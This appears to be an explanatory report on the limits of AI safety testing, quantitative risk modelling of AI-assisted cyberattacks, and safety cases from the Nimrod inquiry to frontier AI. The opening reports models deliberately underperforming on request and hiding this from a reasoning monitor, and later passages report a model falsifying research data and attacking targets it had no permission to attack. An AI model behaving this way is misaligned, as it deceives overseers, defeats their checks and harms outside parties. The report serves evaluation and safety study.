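A model could also do badly on purpose to hide an ability. OpenAI's results show no sign that Astra did this on its own, but it could do so on request. When told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both cut their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Evaluation awareness is similarly hard to measure if a model can keep it out of its written reasoning, so a lower measured rate in a future model would not necessarily mean that the model was less aware of being tested.

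### What a test with no failures can show

Even a model that never recognises a test can pass one by luck. The same rule that limited what could be concluded from 200 years of reactor operation applies here. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. So 300 trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

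Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of one simulated research task. A team that stopped after 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsified data.

Running more trials without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but slowly. OpenAI's monitor found no behaviour at its highest severity level in any of the 54,218 coding tasks. If those tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the rate of such behaviour would be below about 55 in a million. To show that it is below one in a million, OpenAI would need around three million tasks without a failure.

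The assumptions often matter more than the number of trials. If 300 trials repeat 30 situations ten times each, and the model always reacts the same way to the same situation, they count as only 30 trials and the limit rises to almost 10%. If the model instead recognises half of the 300 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit doubles to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit.

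OpenAI had a similar problem with a test based on a real incident. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI published this result in September and six days later added a fuller warning that the absence of failures did not establish reliability in other settings. The test had only two kinds of planted target, and in the UK institute's simulation Astra attacked outsiders in 12% of runs.

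### The case for tests

The disagreement between OpenAI and the institute over Astra is also an argument for testing, because it is easier to work out why two specific tests gave different results than why two general opinions differ. One test had a target planted inside the test system, and the other simulated access to the outside world. Knowing this, researchers can vary one condition at a time, as the institute did when it changed the instructions.

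Tests are also repeatable, which makes comparisons between models more reliable than either model's score alone. An error that affects both models tends to cancel out, as it does in comparisons of reactor designs. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the two models misbehaved equally often. Evaluation awareness might not cancel out, since Astra showed more of it, but when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags.

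Researchers can find and correct mistakes in a published test, but commanders in Vietnam had no comparable way to recount the dead. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that the public marking program for the SEC-bench Pro benchmark sometimes misidentified the cause of a software flaw. OpenAI improved the marking and told the benchmark's maintainer.

Uplift trials resemble real misuse more closely than question-and-answer tests do. Researchers randomly divide people without expert training into two groups, give one an AI model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and set both the same harmless laboratory task. Participants with the model have to ask it useful questions, spot bad advice and do the work by hand, which question-and-answer tests don't require. OpenAI gives such studies considerable weight and says that further ones could change its decision to treat Astra as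 High in biology.

Trials that compare people working with and without AI can give imprecise results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 50 people succeed without AI and 20 of 50 with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% range for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Volunteers may also be less determined than a terrorist, and a trial can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. These trials also cannot measure what a model might do on its own, which was a large part of the concern about Astra.

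### How far the comparison with body counts holds

Test scores, like the body count, are easy to collect and stand for something nobody can measure directly. The people who report either number also have a stake in it. Army officers always gained from a higher count, whereas AI developers have mixed incentives, because a high score on a hacking test impresses customers but can also trigger costly safeguards and delay a release. On tests of a model's conduct, however, developers always prefer fewer failures.

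The Army kept rewarding high counts after it had evidence that they no longer tracked progress. With Astra, OpenAI distrusted a perfect score on a public benchmark, built a new test from more recent flaws, and delayed its product while it strengthened the safeguards. That record does not show the same metric fixation, but it is one case, reported by the company itself, about a danger that demonstrations showed clearly. A threshold that depends on a model's conduct would be a harder test of whether a developer acts on bad news.

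The comparison with Vietnam makes AI testing look easier than it is in one respect, because an AI model can respond to being measured. The enemy in Vietnam could avoid battle, but the dead could not change how soldiers counted them, and the number of captured weapons gave an independent check on the number of bodies. If a model recognises tests in general, a second test may mislead in the same direction as the first. Adding more tests of the same kind would then do little good, and evidence from real use, such as monitoring and incident reports, would become more valuable because it does not depend on a test that convincingly imitates real use.

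## Threat models and numerical estimates of AI harm

OpenAI's tests of Astra measured what the model could do, but not how many attacks it would make possible or how much damage those attacks would cause. To estimate harm, assessors need a threat model and a numerical estimate for each of its steps. SaferAI, a research organisation, led one of the first full attempts in 2025 and built nine threat models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In most of them, AI raised the expected damage. Human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, and their estimates were sometimes more than ten times those of an AI model playing the part of experts. For now, such estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that an AI system is safe enough.

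### Building a threat model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which produces the threat model, and risk estimation, which adds the numbers. It finds that most existing work treats the two separately, so the numbers tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) classify cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack. Five levels of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies), sixteen kinds of target and seven kinds of attack give 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) chose nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages)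 to state espionage. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

Because the team left out attacks where it expected AI to help little, a rise in most of the nine scenarios doesn't show that AI makes most kinds of attack worse. The preference for past attacks also biases the selection against new kinds, such as attacks by an AI agent acting on its own behalf. The team acknowledges this bias but considers it tolerable for a twelve-month forecast, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period.

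A threat model that assumed close human direction of AI-enabled cyberattacks would have gone out of date during 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported that year. In the earlier one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, but still directed much of the operation. By November, a state-sponsored group was leaving 80–90% of the tactical work to AI.

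Even a well-chosen scenario leaves out some routes by which an attacker may succeed. Statisticians usually allow for this with a "leak" term, an extra chance of success from unmodelled causes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, as war planners in effect did with fire damage. In an invented example, if the modelled routes give an attacker a 5% chance of success and the missing routes independently give 3%, the true chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%, so the model omits more than a third of the risk.

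AI companies have generally done less than this. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Jackson and colleagues reviewed companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found many undefined words, such as "meaningful" and "significant". Some thresholds did not specify whether the person using the model was a novice or an expert. Many companies compared a new model with existing AI models instead of with a world without AI, which can hide a growing danger because each increase looks small. If each release adds 10% to the danger from the last, ten releases multiply it by 2.6.

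### From scenarios to dollars

Murray and colleagues go through six steps to turn a scenario into an estimate of yearly damage.

1. They choose the scenarios.
2. They split each one into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into a network, all of which the attacker has to complete.
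3. They estimate a baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no useful help from AI. This relies on incident data, past cases and review by a cybersecurity expert.
4. They pick tests to indicate how capable an AI model is. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
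5. They ask experts to link the tests to the factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain stage if a given puzzle were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.
6. They combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage.

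A made-up case shows why the team splits the risk into factors. Without AI, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly damage is $50 million. With AI, 150 attackers each make 15 attempts a year, 7.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1.2 million. No factor has risen by more than half, but the yearly damage has quadrupled to about $200 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who sets all four factors 50% too high gets a result about five times the correct value.

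The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect more attempts. Suppose one expert thinks AI will quadruple both and another expects no change in either. Keeping each expert's answers together gives multipliers of 16 and 1, which average 8.5. Mixing answers from different experts would give an average of 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5).

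### What the nine models indicated

Murray and colleagues ran the nine models at two levels of AI ability. One matched the best test results of autumn 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The other was that of a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both tests. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level raised the expected damage above the baseline, and the hypothetical AI raised it further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

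Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the 2025 level. This is plausible, since AI models write convincing messages and can gather information about a target. But neither test measures the ability to deceive people, so this estimate involved guessing a model's skill at deception from its skill at solving hacking puzzles.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell, partly because the estimators judged that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest of the fall was probably an artefact of the estimators often giving much narrower ranges for the world with AI than for the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage.

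The study's formula for quantities such as damage shows how this happens. It calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack ranges from $1 million to $30 million and is most likely $2 million, so the average is $6.5 million. An estimator judges that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $6 million. The average falls to about $2.8 million, although the estimator thinks a typical attack has become worse. Ranges also narrowed for individual factors in some other scenarios, so the estimated increases in those scenarios may be too small.

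Two of the models' assumptions instead raise the estimated harm: that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, as if the developer's safeguards did not exist, and that companies adopt no new defences in response. The team defends the first by pointing out that determined users can still get round most safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

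Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the comparisons can help set priorities.

### Simulated experts

Human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors, each assessed at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, followed by a second round. The team skipped factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI, but the process still took weeks or months.

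For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values. The team also gave the simulated experts the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the nine people.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that an AI model able to do harder tasks would help attackers less, which makes little sense because that model can do all the easier tasks too.

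This comparison doesn't show that the human experts were right. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. If experts knew the limits of their knowledge, those furthest from the group's average should have given the widest ranges. This was largely true for some of the nine, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to the distance from the average.

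An analyst also cannot simply scale up the simulated answers. Measured against the human estimates, the simulated ones were too low in the ransomware scenario. But *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of simulated panels, cites earlier research in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias. If the direction of the error changes from task to task, no fixed correction will work.

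Five personas simulated by one AI model help less than five human experts. The personas' answers were more alike than the experts' answers, and any error the model makes about cybercrime can affect all five. Averaging their answers removes some random variation but leaves the shared error.

### When the steps depend on each other

Shared causes also matter within a single attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

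Now suppose that every step depends on the attacker's skill. In 30% of attempts the attacker is skilled, and each step has a 90% chance of working. In the rest, each step has only about a 4% chance. Each step still succeeds 30% of the time overall (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.3), but all five succeed about 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.9⁵), more than seventy times as often as if the steps were independent. An analyst who knew only the overall success rate of each step could not tell these two cases apart.

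Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking experts how likely each step is once the previous one has succeeded. In the example, success at the first step makes it 90% likely that the attacker is skilled, so the second step has about an 81% chance of success and each later step about 90%. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives 18% again. The method works if experts answer the question as intended, but an expert who gives the overall rate of 30% for every step reintroduces the error. The team also left out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

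In 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts. They report that most current risk models assume their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the links between factors quickly becomes hard, because five factors have 10 possible links between pairs and ten factors have 45. With little data, estimates of these links can add more uncertainty than they remove.

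The test scores create an even broader dependence between estimates. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model hid them, every estimate based on those scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if a risk model included it.

### Two other approaches

Jackson and colleagues start from a risk limit that a company or government does not want to cross, then ask which conditions would push the risk past it. They connect these conditions in a Bayesian network. SaferAI's team also calculates with Bayesian networks, but these follow the stages of particular attacks. Jackson and colleagues want their network to cover the wider balance between attackers and defenders and to show, as evidence arrives, how close the risk is to the limit.

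In a small invented network for phishing, there is a 40% chance that a new AI model can write messages as well as an expert fraudster. If it can, 12% of recipients fall for them, and if not, 4% do. The expected rate is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 4%, or 7.2%. If a new test raises the 40% to 80%, the expected rate rises to 10.4%. A company that had set its limit at 10% would then have to act, whereas a threshold worded as "significant assistance" would leave room for argument.

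Such a network can also combine expert opinion with data. An analyst might treat an expert's estimate of 20% as 2 successes in 10 attempts. If 16 of 40 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. The expert's estimate has less influence as data accumulate.

The number of probabilities someone has to supply for a Bayesian network grows quickly. A yes-or-no condition that depends on five others needs 32, one for each combination, and a condition that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to showing attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive limit.

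Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more worried about scenarios that nobody has thought of. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they argue that current assessments test a small selection of familiar dangers and often don't record why the assessors chose them. Their method starts from the AI system's abilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and what its tools and access allow it to do. Assessors work forwards from each of these to possible harms, and backwards from harms to whatever could enable them. This lets them include harms that involve no human attacker, and harms that come from the system's incompetence as well as its skill.

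Because there is so little data, the assessors place each risk in a broad band, typically spanning a factor of ten, rather than giving an exact probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a dangerous ability exists, a 10% chance that someone misuses it if it does, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes serious harm. The overall chance of serious harm is then 0.09%, which falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A band conveys the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places, but it can still be too narrow. If the last two estimates could each be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to about one in 120.

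Murray and colleagues call the wider search systematic but say it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. They examine nine in detail and accept gaps in coverage, while Wisakanto and colleagues accept rougher estimates to reduce those gaps. Neither choice is clearly better, and an assessor could use the wider search to decide which scenarios to model in detail.

### Coverage, outcomes and circularity

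Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because they leave out much of what could go wrong. Adding a missing scenario can only increase the total risk, but the estimates for scenarios already included may be too high. SaferAI's assumptions about safeguards and defences could have this effect, so an analyst would also need to check them before calling the result a lower bound.

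Adding detail to a threat model does not necessarily improve an estimate. Narrow questions are often easier to answer, and answering them can show which step limits an attacker. But Murray and colleagues point out that an expert asked a broad question, such as whether a state agency would get into a network, can consider routes that a detailed model omits. Workshop participants warned that a complicated model can give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor.

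The hardest problem is checking the results, because the AI catastrophes that assessors most want to predict have not happened. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, victims often do not disclose them, reports of the same damage vary widely, and public databases of software flaws seldom record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find recent attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

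SaferAI's team has therefore relied mostly on indirect checks. In one, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent all twelve to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine numbers were right. In another check, simulated experts gave similar answers whether the question used results from Cybench or BountyBench, though an estimator could do this and still be consistently wrong.

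Using AI models as experts is partly circular, because they may share the blind spots of the systems they assess. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of the estimates, and its own score on Cybench helped set the level of AI ability it was estimating. There is no sign that it skewed its answers to make AI look safer, and its low estimates for the ransomware scenario have other possible explanations. But Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may become more aware of an assessment's purpose, and that their answers could become strategically biased. Workshop participants still wanted to test simulated experts further, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

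### Why put numbers on it

Supporters of these models accept most of the criticisms but reply that vague wording has the same problems and makes them harder to see. If a company writes that its model will not "significantly" increase cybercrime, hardly any later event can prove it wrong. But if the forecast is a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, someone has to explain why.

Murray and colleagues could trace the two falls in expected damage partly to narrow ranges because the estimators had given ranges and reasons. If the study had reported only that AI had "limited impact" on espionage, probably no one would have noticed the artefact. Numbers also show where people disagree. In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts mostly agreed about the chance that each step would succeed, so a researcher who wants to resolve their disagreement should study the number of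 attackers and the damage they cause.

The reply depends on somebody checking the prediction, and on the predicted change being large enough to notice. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts many more ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They think companies that track cybercrime would see this effect. A 20% rise would be much harder to detect, because ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. AI and defences also change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a trend to one of them.

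Parts of a model can be tested more quickly. SaferAI's team wants to publish predictions before uplift trials begin and then compare them with the results. This comparison can show whether access to AI helps a novice complete one stage of an attack as much as the experts expected, but not how many criminals will attempt an attack.

### Ranking safeguards or certifying safety

At present, the evidence supports using these models to compare safeguards and to decide what to measure next. Suppose one model estimates yearly damage at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but in both, safeguard A prevents more damage than B, and B more than C. A company using them still doesn't know how large the danger is, but it has a reason to start with A. Jackson and colleagues regard such agreement between models with different assumptions as a useful sign, even when their totals are far apart.

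A ranking can still be wrong if all the models contain the same mistake. Suppose a company facing the earlier five-step attack can afford only one of two safeguards. The first halves every attacker's success rate at one of the five steps. The second keeps some skilled attackers from getting access, which lowers their share of attempts from 30% to 20%.

| Safeguard | Fall in successful attacks if the analyst assumes independent steps | Fall if skill affects every step |
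|---|---|---|
| Halve the success rate of one step | 50% | 50% |
| Cut the skilled share from 30% to 20% | 81% | 33% |

An analyst who assumes the five steps are independent sees their average success rate fall from 30% to about 21%, multiplies the rates, and picks the wrong safeguard. The nuclear regulator's 1979 rule, which allowed comparisons only between sufficiently similar cases, is sensible here too. Comparing two ways of hardening the same step is safer than comparing a technical defence with a limit on who can use the model.

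Certifying an absolute level of risk requires much more. American aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as a model, allow a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation has an enormous record of flights, and engineers can test the parts. Even so, Touzet and colleagues found that aviation and the four other industries they examined combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its calculated risk. They think developers can't yet give strong guarantees of that kind for AI, because nobody designed the inner workings of current models by hand or understands them well.

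If a model estimates yearly damage at $200 million and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from $20 million to $2 billion. The gap between human and simulated experts shows that an error of this size is realistic, even before counting the scenarios the model leaves out. If the limit is $1 billion, a regulator should not accept such an estimate as proof that the risk is below it. An estimate far above the limit is more informative, because missing scenarios could only add to it. If it stays above the limit after analysts allow for safeguards and better defences, the company has good reason to act before anyone knows the exact figure.

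## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

A risk estimate that could be ten times too high or too low cannot show by itself that an AI system is safe enough to release. That takes a safety case, an argument that combines the estimate with test results and safeguards. British regulators have asked for safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and rail for decades. In the best-known failure of a safety case, engineers listed the fire hazard that later destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod but never properly assessed it. AI companies could make most of the same mistakes. Their evidence about a model can also go out of date within months, a problem the Nimrod's engineers did not have.

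### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines along its corridors at night. The *claim* at the top of the safety case is that the robot will not injure anyone. The *argument* is that it will always detect a person in time to stop. It detects people 3 metres ahead and stops within half a metre. Stopping takes one second, during which a person walking towards it covers about 1.5 metres, leaving about a metre between them. The *evidence* is sensor readings and 200 braking tests. The *assumptions* include dry floors and people who walk rather than run.

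Suppose the cleaners mop at night, and the brakes are a third as strong on a wet floor. The robot then needs 1.5 metres and three seconds to stop. The person covers 4.5 metres in that time, so the two collide unless the person notices. The claim is false even though every braking test is still accurate. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The hospital could resolve it by keeping the robot out of wet corridors, and should then write that rule into the case.

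Real cases have many layers of smaller claims, which engineers often draw as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. It stresses that engineers should start the case when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

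### How the Nimrod's fire hazard got through

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, soon after mid-air refuelling. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers, worked on Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of his staff from the ministry. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that Haddon-Cave's conclusions, and his naming of the people at fault, left no doubt about his independence.

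The danger had built up over three decades. According to the executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

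Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct. Between 40% and 70% therefore had at least one of these gaps.

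At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, said they had graded an explosion in that bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action.

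Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been on the aircraft for only about the last twelve of those years and the RAF used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have been a "wake up call". NASA's managers had similarly treated the Shuttle's safe landings as evidence that it was safe.

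The people who knew the Nimrod best had no part in its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the crews or engineers at the aircraft's home base had helped with it, and that very few even knew it existed.

He concluded that with proper skill and care the engineers would have found and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. It is hard to dispute that they would have found the hazard, since H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to assess it. It is a little less certain that the ministry would then have acted. Its support organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and the Nimrod's replacement was late, so grounding or rebuilding the fleet would have been difficult. Officials never had to make that choice because they believed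 the assessment was finished.

### Haddon-Cave's reforms

BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general. He thought they were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Their authors set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but seldom checked whether their conclusions were right.

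Little of this was new. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector had complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, with these changes:

- The regulator and the armed forces would write the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it.
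- Front-line crews and maintainers would have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft would have one concise case that lasted for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The name would change to "risk case", to remind authors that they were managing risk and not assuming safety.
- The authors would have to confirm that risks were "as low as reasonably practicable", a British standard known as ALARP, instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe.

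The government accepted the institutional part of his advice. The minister's response included a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, now counts that authority among the most significant outcomes of the review. But the ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of a risk case, according to Feakins and colleagues.

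### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is at fault. She studied safety cases after advising the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending them, and published *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* in 2011. Her main objection is confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and interpret what they find to fit. In the slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she wrote that people can always find evidence to argue that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous.

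If she is right, a persuasive safety case is very weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 of 1,000 systems are safe, and that engineers can write a persuasive case for 90% of the safe systems and 80% of the unsafe ones. Then 720 safe and 160 unsafe systems get one. A persuasive case should therefore raise a regulator's confidence that a system is safe only from 80% to about 82%.

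Leveson (2014) also raised practical objections in *NYTimes*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. She pointed out that a regulator who lets companies choose their own arguments needs experts who can judge any argument. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. She feared that regulators with so few people would accept arguments simply because they sounded good. She also noted that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on prescriptive rules.

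She overstates the role of safety cases in the Nimrod accident in her slides, where she wrote that the investigation placed primary responsibility on their use. Haddon-Cave blamed old design flaws, cost-cutting and named managers at three organisations, and he wanted to keep safety cases. But the failures he described, such as authors who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, closely match what her theory predicts.

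### Replies from the assurance community

Some engineers replied on the mailing list that prescriptive rules also have a weakness, because a company can claim its system is safe by following them without anyone having to explain why they are enough for that particular system. An engineer in the same *NYTimes* discussion added that confirmation bias is a human failing that affects every kind of regulation. This is true, but a method that asks people to defend a conclusion may well make the bias worse.

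Andrew Rae of the University of York took a middle position. He saw no reason why properly done safety cases should be worse than prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently did them properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everybody drives at 50.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) also concede that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They add that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either, because their effects are so hard to measure. All three have spent much of their careers on safety cases, so these concessions carry more weight than they would from an opponent.

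The more constructive reply is to have someone argue the other side. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, proposed treating "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis, which people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it. Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, turns this idea into a procedure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias but usually arrive late, so the people writing a case should look for defeaters at every step. One way is to write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

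Suppose, in the invented example, that a critic looks for fatal flaws in all 880 persuasive cases, finding one in 75% of those for unsafe systems and wrongly rejecting 10% of those for safe ones. That leaves 648 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones, so the regulator can be 94% sure that a surviving case describes a safe system. If the critic catches only 20% of the unsafe systems, the figure is 84%, hardly better than before the review. A reviewer who approves everything unread, as QinetiQ did, gives the regulator no additional confidence.

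In Assurance 2.0, authors assess confidence in a safety case in three ways. They first build the strongest positive argument they can and judge how well the evidence supports it. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they list the remaining doubts, which someone must openly accept. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can replace these three assessments.

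*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple proposal to report how many of the defeaters, or doubts, found in a case have been resolved, such as 8 out of 10. But this count does not distinguish trivial doubts from fatal ones. BAE Systems could have reported that 60% of the Nimrod's hazards were no longer open, even though the hazard that destroyed XV230 was among the 40% that were.

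### A template for a frontier model

AI developers can argue in several ways that a model is safe. In an inability argument, they claim that the model cannot cause a given harm. In a control argument, they accept that it could, but claim that safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, they claim that the model would not cause the harm even though it could.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used for their study. The claim at the top is that deploying the AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it:

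1. The system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
2. The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

To support the claim about conventional attacks, a developer would have to list the realistic attackers, work out which steps of an attack the model might help with, and test it on those steps with its safeguards off. The developer would then argue that if the model does poorly on these tests, it would give attackers little help in practice. This argument holds only if the testers chose the steps that matter and brought out the model's full ability, and both assumptions can be doubted, as in any capability test.

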